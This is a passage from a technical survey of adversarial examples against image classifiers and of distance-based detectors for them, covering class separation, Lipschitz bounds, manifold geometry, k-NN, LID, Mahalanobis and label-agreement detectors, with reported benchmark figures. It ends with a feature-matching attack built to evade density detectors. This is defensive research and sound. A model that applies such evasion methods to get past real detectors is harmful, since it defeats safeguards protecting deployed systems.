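| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The distance measurements leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. By the triangle inequality, a CIFAR-10 test image that moves by 0.031 is still at least 0.189 from every training image of another class. The image has hardly moved in pixel space, so the classifier's mistake must come from how it processes the image.

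These separations are less impressive than they look, because an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.22 requires only one of the 3,072 values to differ by that much. Another problem, raised in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), is that an image can be far from every other class but even farther from the other images in its own class, so its nearest neighbour has the wrong label.

Yang and colleagues use the separation between classes to show that classifiers need not be fragile on these data. Suppose any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier picks the class with the nearest member. An image that moves by up to $r$ is then at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from the others, so it keeps its label, barring exact ties. However, this rule needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and a real reference set contains only a sample.

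With a sample, the labels of the neighbours can be much less stable than their distances. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied regions where two labels both occur. They proved that, for a fixed $k$, the change needed to flip the neighbours' majority vote in these regions shrinks to zero as the data set grows. The bound on the k-NN distance doesn't involve labels, so it still holds.

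### Distance in feature space

The Lipschitz constant of a feature map $\phi$ is the smallest number $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

In other words, $L$ is the most that the map can stretch any distance. If the attacker moves the input by $\delta$, its feature vector moves by at most $L\delta$, and the earlier argument then limits the change in the score:

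$$|s(x') - s(x)| \le L\delta$$

For a chain of layers, $L$ is at most the product of the layers' constants. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.2 could together stretch them by a factor of up to 38. With a constant that large, a change to the input too small to see can move the feature vector far from where it started. An oblivious attacker may trigger the detector this way, but an adaptive attacker can use the same stretching to move the feature vector back towards ordinary ones.

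Stretching also helps to distinguish an attack from harmless noise. If a feature is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, with a weight vector of length 1, a step along the weight vector changes the feature by the full length of the step. A random step of the same length typically changes it by only $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1/55, as much. The two steps can look equally unusual in pixel space, but the attacker has chosen a direction to which the network is sensitive.

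A network that separates similar-looking pictures of different classes needs a large Lipschitz constant. If two pictures are a distance $D$ apart in pixels and their features are $F$ apart, the constant is at least $F/D$. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) reported results consistent with this in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, where they classified MNIST digits by a vote among the 75 nearest stored examples and attacked the classifier. Changing the label took an average $L_2$ change of 3.14 when the vote used raw pixels, 2.11 when it used the features of an ordinary network, and 1.71 when a special training loss had made the classes cluster more tightly. Accuracy on unaltered digits rose from 94.6% to 98.7% and 99.4%, respectively. Their attack was heuristic, so a better one might find smaller changes.

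### What the bound can certify

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter an outcome. For a detector with threshold $\tau$, the Lipschitz bound gives two of them:

- If $s(x) > \tau + L\delta$, the detector will flag $x$ after any change of size up to $\delta$.
- If $s(x) < \tau - L\delta$, the detector will never flag $x$ after such a change, even if the change fools the classifier.

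Classifiers can have a similar certificate. Suppose that an input's feature vector is a distance $a$ from the nearest stored vector with its own label and $b$ from the nearest with another. To reverse their order, an attacker has to move the feature vector by at least $(b-a)/2$, which takes a change to the input of at least

$$\frac{b-a}{2L}$$

Sitawarin and Wagner obtained certificates, which guarantee that changes up to a given size won't alter an input's label, for a nearest-neighbour classifier on top of a Lipschitz network. In such a network, the distance between two outputs is at most a known multiple of the distance between their inputs. On MNIST, the average certified $L_2$ change was 0.86. They could certify 80% of test digits against changes of up to 0.5, but only 36% against changes of up to 1. The certificates don't show whether a detector would flag the altered digit as unusual.

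For ordinary networks the bound is usually too loose to be useful. For example, the detector of Sun and colleagues scales feature vectors to unit length, so no two vectors are more than 2 apart and every score lies between 0 and 2. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 1.74, the product $L\delta$ exceeds 2 when $L$ exceeds 1.15. Above that value, the bound no longer limits how far an attacker could move a score within that range, although this doesn't show that such an attack exists.

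### An adversarial image layer by layer

If small changes grow as they pass through the layers, an adversarial image should start among images of its true class and drift away. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel looked up an image's nearest training examples at each layer and found that the neighbours of adversarial images did change gradually from the true class to the wrong one. In the lower layers, these neighbours also had more mixed labels than those of ordinary images.

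Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, compared different attacks. They trained two small networks on MNIST and a deeper convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and made about 12,000 adversarial images for each. One attack, an $L_0$ attack, changed as few pixels as possible. The others limited the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), the $L_2$ norm or the $L_\infty$ norm. For a given pair of classes, such as 4s that the network had mistaken for 9s, they found each image's nearest training examples from those two classes at every layer and measured the share that came from the true class.

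In the first layers, most neighbours usually came from the true class. With the $L_\infty$ attack, almost all the neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers, though in the convolutional MNIST network this switch happened only at the end. Near the last hidden layer, images from the $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks often still had more neighbours from the true class than from the wrong one, even though the network went on to misclassify them. With the few-pixel attack, a small majority came from the wrong class.

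The size of the change explains only part of this. On CIFAR-10 the $L_\infty$ attack moved images by an average $L_2$ distance of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for the $L_2$ attack, which helps explain why it moved the features further. But the few-pixel attack moved images by 2.19 and had a weaker effect on the neighbours. The attacks' different stopping rules may matter more. The $L_\infty$ attack searched for the image that most strongly fooled the network within its budget. The few-pixel attack stopped at the first wrong answer, and the $L_2$ attack searched for the smallest change that worked, so both tended to finish close to the decision boundary. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of pushing beyond the boundary.

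Pócoš and colleagues got similar results with a second measurement. They approximated each class by the convex hull of nearby training examples (the set of all their weighted averages) and converted the distances back into pixel space so that the layers could be compared. Adversarial images generally moved towards the predicted class, gradually in the fully connected MNIST network and mostly over the last few hidden layers in the other two networks.

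They also checked whether the features of adversarial images mixed with those of ordinary test images. The features mixed on most layers, though those from the $L_\infty$ attack were the most separate towards the last layers. A numerical measure of mixing gave the same result for the MNIST networks but was too unstable to use on CIFAR-10. By contrast, noise patterns that the network classified with at least 95% confidence stayed well separated from the test images at every layer. For these small networks, the labels of an image's neighbours may therefore be better evidence of an attack than its distance from the data as a whole.

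### Why there is so much room off the manifold

The layer study describes how a small change grows, but not why successful changes so often lead off the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute this to codimension, the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the manifold. A classifier that is right everywhere on the manifold can still be wrong just beside it. To resist every attack of size $\epsilon$, it has to be right throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. That tube extends into all the dimensions of the space, while the training data cover only a few.

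They tested this with two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, placed in spaces of various dimensions. They trained a network to tell the circles apart, then used an attack to move points by a distance of 1. The table compares the share of attacks within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle with the share expected for random directions, which follows from the geometry of the sphere.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
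|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | almost 100% |

When the data manifold has low codimension, attacks move inputs perpendicular to it far more often than expected by chance. In high codimension, nearly every direction leads off the manifold, so a perpendicular step is not evidence of an attack.

This account predicts that attacks will rarely change which stored point a distance score treats as nearest, because a perpendicular step moves an image away from all the nearby points at about the same rate. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested a classifier that labels MNIST digits by their nearest neighbour in pixel space. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5, it correctly classified 78% of digits altered by attacks that reduced a specially hardened network's accuracy to 0%, but those attacks targeted the network. Attacks aimed directly at the nearest-neighbour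 classifier fooled it, and the altered digits began to look like digits of the target class.

The predicted distance to the nearest neighbour depends on how densely the reference points cover the manifold. If the manifold is flat and no point on it is more than $g$ from a reference point, a perpendicular step of $\epsilon$ off the manifold leaves the image at most $\sqrt{g^2 + \epsilon^2}$ from its nearest neighbour. The step noticeably increases this distance only if $g$ is not much larger than $\epsilon$. The number of reference points needed for a given $g$ grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension. On a 16-dimensional manifold, halving $g$ takes about 65,000 times as many points.

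### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, doubted that high dimension was enough to explain adversarial examples. They enlarged MNIST pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by about 50, and trained a linear classifier on each set. The changes needed to fool each classifier looked equally strong at both sizes. However, they also added noise to every pixel, which spreads the data a little in every direction, so the experiment isn't a clean test of codimension.

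In their explanation, a decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data without misclassifying much of it. In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees away from the narrow direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. However, for a point one unit from the centre along the wide direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16, and the shortest path across the boundary then runs almost entirely along the narrow direction. They found that this tilting came from overfitting and that stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, reduced it.

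This suggests that Mahalanobis distance should detect attacks that straight-line distance misses. The step along the narrow direction is about 0.15, or some 150 standard deviations, and Mahalanobis distance measures it in standard deviations. A k-NN score treats the whole attack as a step of 0.16, which is noticeable only where the stored points are closer together than that. However, Mahalanobis distance is equally sensitive to harmless variation in the narrow direction, such as a new camera's noise, if the reference set didn't include it.

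*GeoDetect* (2026) reports similar evidence for feature vectors, from attacks on CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in a common space. Adversarial embeddings had more of their length in the directions that clean embeddings use least. The paper also derives this from a lemma, but the lemma assumes that adversarial embeddings deviate from the clean manifold, so the measurement is better evidence.

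### Dimpled boundaries

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how training might bring a decision boundary so close to the images. Early on, the boundary moves until it lies almost along the image manifold. Training then pushes shallow dimples into it, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. A short step perpendicular to the manifold is enough to cross it. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated, as their model predicts.

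To measure the direction of attacks on real images, the researchers approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They divided the length of each attack by the length of its component along the manifold, so a higher ratio means a more perpendicular attack. They also ran attacks that had to stay on the approximate manifold.

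| Data | Ratio for attacks | Ratio for random directions | Length of on-manifold attacks, relative to unrestricted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.70 |

The attacks were at 74 to 80 degrees to the manifold, but random directions are at 78 to 82, and the attacks were closer to perpendicular than random directions only on CIFAR-10. The greater length of the on-manifold attacks adds little evidence, because it follows almost entirely from these angles. If a network is close to linear over small steps, as Shamir and colleagues assume, confining an attack to the manifold should lengthen it by a factor that depends only on the angle between the original attack and the manifold.

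The approximation was also coarse compared with the attacks. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder reproduced images with an average $L_2$ error of 7.88, while an unrestricted attack needed a change of about 0.30. (The mean squared error also reported would imply an $L_2$ error of about 0.55, still larger than the attack.) These results support the claim that attacks mostly leave the manifold, but not the stronger claim that networks are especially vulnerable to changes that leave it. A detector that measured only how far an image had left the manifold would have trouble telling an attack from random noise of the same size.

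The dimpled model also implies that training a network on adversarial images should deepen the dimples, so that attacks have to be longer and run partly along the manifold, towards images of the target class. The extra length should make attacks easier for a distance detector to catch, but movement along the manifold adds less to the score than movement away from it.

None of these explanations covers every attack. In 2019, Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles, but they also found adversarial examples on it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) concludes that the manifold hypothesis can't be the full explanation.

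## Detectors that use distance to catch adversarial images

A detector can measure how far an input is from its nearest training images, or it can check whether those images carry the label that the network predicted. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat", but 60 of the 75 training images with the most similar feature vectors are dogs. If all 75 are close by, the k-NN distance is low and the photograph passes a distance threshold, but the mismatched labels show that something is wrong. A picture of static may be far from every training image, but it can still pass the label check if its nearest neighbours are all frogs and the network also labels it "frog".

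### Density around the predicted class

The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, which Reuben Feinman and three colleagues built on the off-manifold hypothesis in 2017, takes the feature vector $\phi(x)$ from the last hidden layer and notes the class $t$ that the network predicts. It then estimates how densely the training images of that class, $X_t$, surround the vector:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

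A low density suggests that an image is adversarial. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. With $\sigma = 1$, a training image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001. If $\sigma$ is small compared with the usual distances, the nearest training image contributes almost all of the density, so ranking images by density is nearly the same as ranking them by nearest-neighbour distance within the predicted class.

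Because the sum leaves out all other classes, this score also detects when an image's label conflicts with the labels of its neighbours. The image labelled "cat" that lies among dogs has few cats nearby, so its density is low even though it is close to many training images.

Feinman and his colleagues paired the density with a measure of the network's uncertainty. They ran the network repeatedly on the same image, switching off a random subset of its units each time, and recorded how much the output varied. They then combined the two measures with a logistic regression, which turns several scores into one probability using weights fitted to labelled examples.

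### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In 2018 Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed a score based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by eight in a solid. In general the number within radius $r$ grows like $r^d$, so the growth rate gives an estimate of the dimension $d$ around a point, called the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

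Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, give the estimator in the form that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel derived in 2004. With $r_j(x)$ as the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, it is

$$\hat d(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Some versions divide by $k$ instead of $k-1$, which multiplies every estimate by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

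For example, an input on a flat manifold might have its four nearest neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. If an attack moves the input 3 units at right angles to the manifold, a neighbour that was at distance $\rho$ is now at distance $\sqrt{\rho^2 + 9}$, by Pythagoras.

| Position of the input | Distances to four neighbours | k-NN distance, k = 4 | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the manifold | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1.27 |
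| 3 units off it | 3.16, 3.61, 4.24, 5 | 5 | 3.16 |

The k-NN distance rises by 25%, while the LID estimate is 2.5 times as high. A point well off the manifold is at similar distances from all its neighbours, as it would be in a high-dimensional space. LID can therefore be more sensitive than distance to the steps perpendicular to the manifold that many attacks take. But LID ignores scale, so an input with neighbours at distances of 100, 200, 300 and 400 gets the same score as one with neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

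In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) describe how Ma and colleagues turned the LID estimate into a detector. For each ordinary image, Ma's team made an adversarial version and a version with random noise. They computed LID at every layer for all three, then fitted a logistic regression to separate the adversarial images from the other two kinds. Including the noisy images as harmless examples should stop the detector from treating every disturbance as an attack. The neighbours came from small batches of about 100 images, which reduces the computation needed for the search but leaves few neighbours from any one class.

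Ma and colleagues found that adversarial images had consistently higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than ordinary ones in the hidden layers. The LID score uses neither the neighbours' labels nor the labels the network predicts.

### Mahalanobis distance at every layer

Also in 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score with shared covariance, $M_\ell(x)$, at every layer $\ell$ of a classifier and combined the results in a weighted sum:

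$$s(x) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, M_\ell(x)$$

The weights come from a logistic regression fitted to ordinary and adversarial images. Before scoring an input, the detector also shifts it slightly to reduce its distance, which is meant to make ordinary and unusual inputs easier to separate.

Since $M_\ell$ is the distance to the nearest class, the predicted label does not affect it. A photograph that the classifier labels "cat" but that lies in the middle of the dogs scores as ordinary. The detector relies on the attack leaving the image noticeably far from every class in at least one layer. Lee and colleagues reported better detection than with LID and attributed the improvement to their use of the Mahalanobis distance, where LID uses straight-line distance.

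### Checking the neighbours' labels

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel used distance only to find the neighbours and based the score on their labels. They ran every training image through the finished network and stored its output at each layer. For a new input $x$, they looked up the $k$ training images with the most similar outputs at each layer, where similarity means a small angle between the vectors. The nonconformity of a candidate label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

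$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_\ell \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\ell(x) : i \ne j \,\}\right|$$

Here $\Omega_\ell(x)$ is the list of the $k$ neighbours' labels at layer $\ell$. To decide whether a given count is unusually high, they set aside a calibration set of ordinary labelled images that the network had not trained on, and computed each one's nonconformity with its true label. The support for label $j$ is then the share of calibration images that conform no better than $x$ does:

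$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of calibration scores. The method predicts the label with the largest $p_j$ and calls that largest value the input's credibility. It also reports a "confidence", which is one minus the second-largest $p_j$.

Suppose a network has three layers, $k = 5$, and someone has altered a handwritten 4 so that the network reads it as a 9. The nearest neighbours are four 4s and one 9 at the first layer, two 4s and three 9s at the second, and five 9s at the third. The nonconformity is 6 for the label 9 and 9 for the label 4. If ten calibration images have scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7, only one score is at least 6, so the label 9 gets $p = 0.1$. No calibration score reaches 9, so the label 4 gets $p = 0$, as does every other label. The method therefore predicts a 9 with a confidence of 1 and a credibility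 of 0.1. The high confidence means only that the other labels have even less support, so credibility is the better signal of an attack.

A defender who flags inputs with credibility below 5% will flag at most about 5% of ordinary inputs on average. This follows from the same ranking argument used to calibrate a distance threshold. Setting the threshold this way requires no adversarial examples, but it doesn't guarantee how many attacks the detector will catch.

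Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. They used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 or 850 calibration images. On ordinary test images, the method was about as accurate as the network alone. It scored 99.1% on MNIST, where the network scored 99.2%, and was slightly more accurate than the network on the other two datasets. They then tried three attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues; the basic iterative method (BIM), a version of FGSM that takes many smaller steps; and the $L_2$ attack of Carlini and Wagner (CW). The table gives the share of adversarial images that still received the correct label, first from the network alone and then from the neighbour method.

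| Data | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
| SVHN | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The method recovered the correct label for most CW images but few BIM images. This fits what Pócoš and colleagues later found: $L_2$ attacks that stop near the decision boundary, as CW did here, often leave an image with more neighbours from its true class than from the wrong one.

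Most of the adversarial traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5, while the network had often given FGSM and BIM images a probability above 0.9 for the wrong class. But Papernot and McDaniel reported credibility mainly as graphs of accuracy at each credibility level, which don't measure detection, and they did not give a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Their adaptive attack on the first layer's features often succeeded on SVHN.

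Two of their other results suggest that neighbour labels carry useful information. They searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images with high credibility for a label other than the official one, and found mislabelled digits. The score was also low for pictures far from the training data, even though it ignores distance, because in this test the pictures' neighbours had mixed labels. Images of letters had an average credibility of 6% on the digit network, compared with an average probability of 33% from the network itself.

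### Training images that support the prediction

Cohen and colleagues started from a different question, namely which training images led the network to its answer. Influence functions estimate how the loss on one image would change if a particular training image had slightly more weight in training:

$$I(z, x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training image, $x$ the image under test, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $H_\theta$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A negative value means extra weight on $z$ would lower the loss, so $z$ is "helpful" to the prediction, while a positive value means $z$ is "harmful".

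For an ordinary image, the most helpful training images usually lie near it in feature space, but for an adversarial image they often lie far away. The detector finds the $M$ most helpful and $M$ most harmful training images. It records each one's distance from the input's feature vector and its rank among the input's neighbours, and passes these numbers to a logistic regression.

Most of this information was redundant. Against DeepFool, an attack that steps to the nearest decision boundary, the distances to the helpful images alone gave an AUROC of 0.998 on CIFAR-10, as good as using all the measurements. The distances to the harmful images gave only 0.821. The useful part of the detector therefore resembles Feinman's density score, since both measure distance to training images that ought to support the predicted label. However, this detector chooses those images differently, and its method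 takes a lot of computation because each new input requires an influence calculation for every training image. To make the test feasible, Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images at that stage.

They also attacked their own detector, which reduced its accuracy by only about one percentage point. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack moved the altered image towards training images that supported its original label, whereas an attacker would want the image to resemble those of the wrong class.

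### Four detectors on the same attacks

Cohen and colleagues compared their detector with LID, layer-wise Mahalanobis distance and a detector they built from the label support in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. They trained a ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. All the attacks in this comparison were oblivious.

Besides FGSM, DeepFool and CW, they used JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, and PGD, which takes repeated steps within a fixed budget. The sixth attack, EAD, is a variant of CW that also penalises the $L_1$ size of the change. These are the AUROCs on the two CIFAR collections:

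| Data | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neighbour labels | 0.878 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.932 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence and neighbours | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.951 |
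| CIFAR-100 | Neighbour labels | 0.937 | 0.835 | 0.767 | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.784 |
| CIFAR-100 | LID | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.737 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.621 | 0.744 | 0.785 | 0.629 |
| CIFAR-100 | Influence and neighbours | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.772 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.749 |

The influence detector was best or tied for best in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, counting SVHN. Mahalanobis distance beat LID in 17 of the 18, which supports Lee and colleagues' claim.

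The benefit of using the neighbours' labels is clearest on CIFAR-100. DeepFool, CW and EAD search for small changes that just cross the decision boundary, so the altered image can stay close to the data. Against these three attacks, the label detector beat both LID and Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin. Against FGSM, which takes one large step without searching for the boundary, Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect and the label detector was weaker. The pattern is much weaker on CIFAR-10, where all four detectors did well against DeepFool and CW.

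On CIFAR-100, a batch of 100 images contains on average one from each class, so nearly all of an image's neighbours in the batch come from other classes. LID's estimate therefore captures little of the shape of the data around the image's own class, which may explain why LID was close to random guessing against DeepFool and EAD.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the label detector used only the last hidden layer while the others used every layer. Cohen and colleagues got very poor results when they tried the label detector on all layers, even though the method was originally meant to compare labels across layers. However, they fed the label support into a logistic regression, whereas Papernot and McDaniel had simply added up the disagreements, so the two versions could behave differently.

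The ranking also depends on the measure. When all the detectors used only the last hidden layer and were scored on yes-or-no decisions about CW attacks on CIFAR-10, the label detector was right 93.5% of the time and the influence detector 92.0%. If the influence detector's errors were split evenly between ordinary and adversarial images, it would flag about 8% of ordinary images.

### Training the detector on the attack

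In their original designs, kernel density, LID, layer-wise Mahalanobis distance and the influence detector all end in a logistic regression fitted to adversarial images. The fifth detector, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, originally needed only ordinary images, but the version in the comparison also used a logistic regression. For each attack in the table, Cohen and colleagues fitted every detector to validation images they had altered with that attack, and used the same images to choose settings such as the number of neighbours.

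This inflates the results because attacks differ in how much they disturb each layer. A logistic regression can learn which layers a known attack disturbs most and give them the most weight. In practice, a defender rarely knows which attack to expect, and weights learned from one attack may work poorly against another.

Cohen and colleagues also fitted the detectors to FGSM images and tested them on the other attacks. Most of the detectors used fewer layers in this test than in the main one, so only the label detector's results can be compared directly. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC fell by less than 0.02 for every attack. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.767 to 0.624 against DeepFool and from 0.784 to 0.627 against EAD. Cohen and colleagues add that all the methods did worse on unfamiliar attacks when the detectors used every layer. The extra layers that raise scores in the main test therefore seem to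 help most when the attack is already known.

The test was also lenient about false alarms, because it excluded every image that the network misclassified before any attack. An ordinary image that the network misclassifies may well have neighbours with the wrong labels, as an adversarial one does. A deployed detector would receive such images and probably flag many of them.

### Detectors since 2025

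Razmjoo and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of gradients instead of features. For each image, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer, which describes how training on that image would change those weights. The detector keeps a reference set of gradients from ordinary images, 50 of them in one experiment. It adds the new image's gradient to this set and re-estimates the set's dimension. It flags the image if the result falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for ordinary images.

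On CIFAR-10 the detection rate was 92.7% against DeepFool, 96.4% against FGSM, 98.4% against BIM, and 100% against PGD and CW. On photographs from COCO, a larger and more varied collection, the rate ranged from 85.4% to 95.3%. The two percentile limits imply a false-positive rate of about 20%, so these figures aren't comparable with detection rates measured at a 5% false-positive rate.

A more serious problem is that the procedure takes the image's true label as an input. If $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient for the last layer's weights is

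$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,\phi(x)^{\top}$$

Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and one other class 0.01. The length of $p - e_y$ is 0.014. If an attack swaps the two probabilities, the length becomes 1.40, so for feature vectors of equal length the gradient is 99 times as long. Any misclassified image will stand out in this way, even if no one has tampered with it. A defender who knew the true label could catch every successful attack by comparing that label with the prediction. The results may differ considerably if the detector has to use the predicted label.

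The reported advantage over earlier detectors is also hard to assess, because Razmjoo and colleagues credit the earlier detectors' results to a 2019 paper that is older than most of those detectors. They did not test an adaptive attacker. They say they focused mainly on non-adaptive attacks and leave robustness to adaptive ones for future work.

Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, use a form of label agreement that needs no stored neighbours. They represent each class by one prototype, the average feature vector of its training images, and scale all vectors so that their entries are positive and add up to 1. The detector finds the nearest prototype twice, using a different distance each time, and flags the input if the two answers belong to different classes. One distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prototype $c$ and the feature vector $p$, a standard measure of the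 difference between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p) = \sum_i c_i \ln\frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

The other distance counts the entries where $c$ and $p$ differ by more than a fixed fraction of their average difference. If the differences in four entries are 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3, and with a fraction of 0.75 only one entry exceeds the cut-off of 2.25. If the same total is spread evenly, as 3, 3, 3 and 3, all four exceed it. The count therefore depends on how widely the difference is spread. Using both distances is meant to stop an attack with a limited budget from evading both at once.

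The network needs fine-tuning on ordinary images before the two distances agree often enough to be useful. Without it, only about 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images passed the detector with the correct label. The fine-tuning uses no adversarial images, so the detector isn't fitted to particular attacks.

Li and Shoukry prove that a change to the feature vector cannot make both distances favour the same wrong class if the change is small enough and the class prototypes are far enough apart. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, 3,345 of 5,000 test images met the theorem's conditions. After a PGD attack, the detector either flagged each of these images or still classified it correctly. It did so for only 42% of the remaining 1,655.

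The proof has two limits that matter for security. It applies only if the attack changes no entry of the feature vector by more than 3/16 of its value, and a small change to the pixels can cause a larger change than this if the network stretches distances enough. In the outline of the proof, the cut-off also depends on the attack, but a defender has to fix the cut-off before seeing the attack.

The strongest version of the detector adds features that move the prototypes further apart, and its reported recall on CIFAR-10 is 0.97. But this figure counts an attacked image as caught if the network still classifies it correctly, even when the detector raises no alarm. The plain detection rates were 71.3% for PGD, 73.5% for FGSM and 68.8% for CW, with a clean accuracy of 87.0%. All of these detection results come from standard attacks. Li and Shoukry also plot how feature vectors change under an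 attack that targets both distances at once, but they give no detection rate for it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, return to Mahalanobis distance and try to protect its mean and covariance from contaminated reference data. One of their estimators uses only the most compact subset of the reference points, the $h$ out of $n$ whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. If $h$ is 75% of $n$, an attacker must replace more than a quarter of the points in some class to make the estimates grow without limit, though replacing fewer can still shift them by a finite amount. Each class has its own covariance matrix, but the matrices share some structure, so fitting them takes less data.

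Zhang and colleagues compared this detector with LID and the original Mahalanobis detector on images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it detected FGSM and BIM at least as well as both. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than the original Mahalanobis detector against CW and DeepFool, two of the three attacks that distance scores had detected least well on the same data in 2019. They suspect that the joint covariance estimates become unstable with so many classes and dimensions. The final decision is again made by a classifier trained on the scores of both ordinary and adversarial images, and they report no test against an adaptive attacker.

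## Attacks that place an input's features among ordinary ones

A year before Feinman and his colleagues proposed their density detector, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had already described an attack well suited to evading it. They altered a photograph slightly so that its features nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph, which they called the guide. With $x$ as the original image, $g$ as the guide and $\phi$ as the map from an image to its features at a chosen layer, the attack solves

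$$\min_{x'} \|\phi(x') - \phi(g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < \delta$$

This objective doesn't include a class label, but matching the guide's features usually changes the predicted label to the guide's. Sabour and colleagues attacked CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, on 100 random pairs of images with a perturbation limit of 10/255. CaffeNet assigned the altered image the guide's label in 95 cases and the original's label in none. On the other networks they tested, the altered image received the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

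### Testing whether the copy is an outlier

Small changes to the images moved their features a long way. In a larger test with more than 20,000 pairs, only 8% of the altered images had features closer to those of their originals than is typical for two images of the original's class. The altered images' features usually ended up very close to the guide's, often closer than those of any real image.

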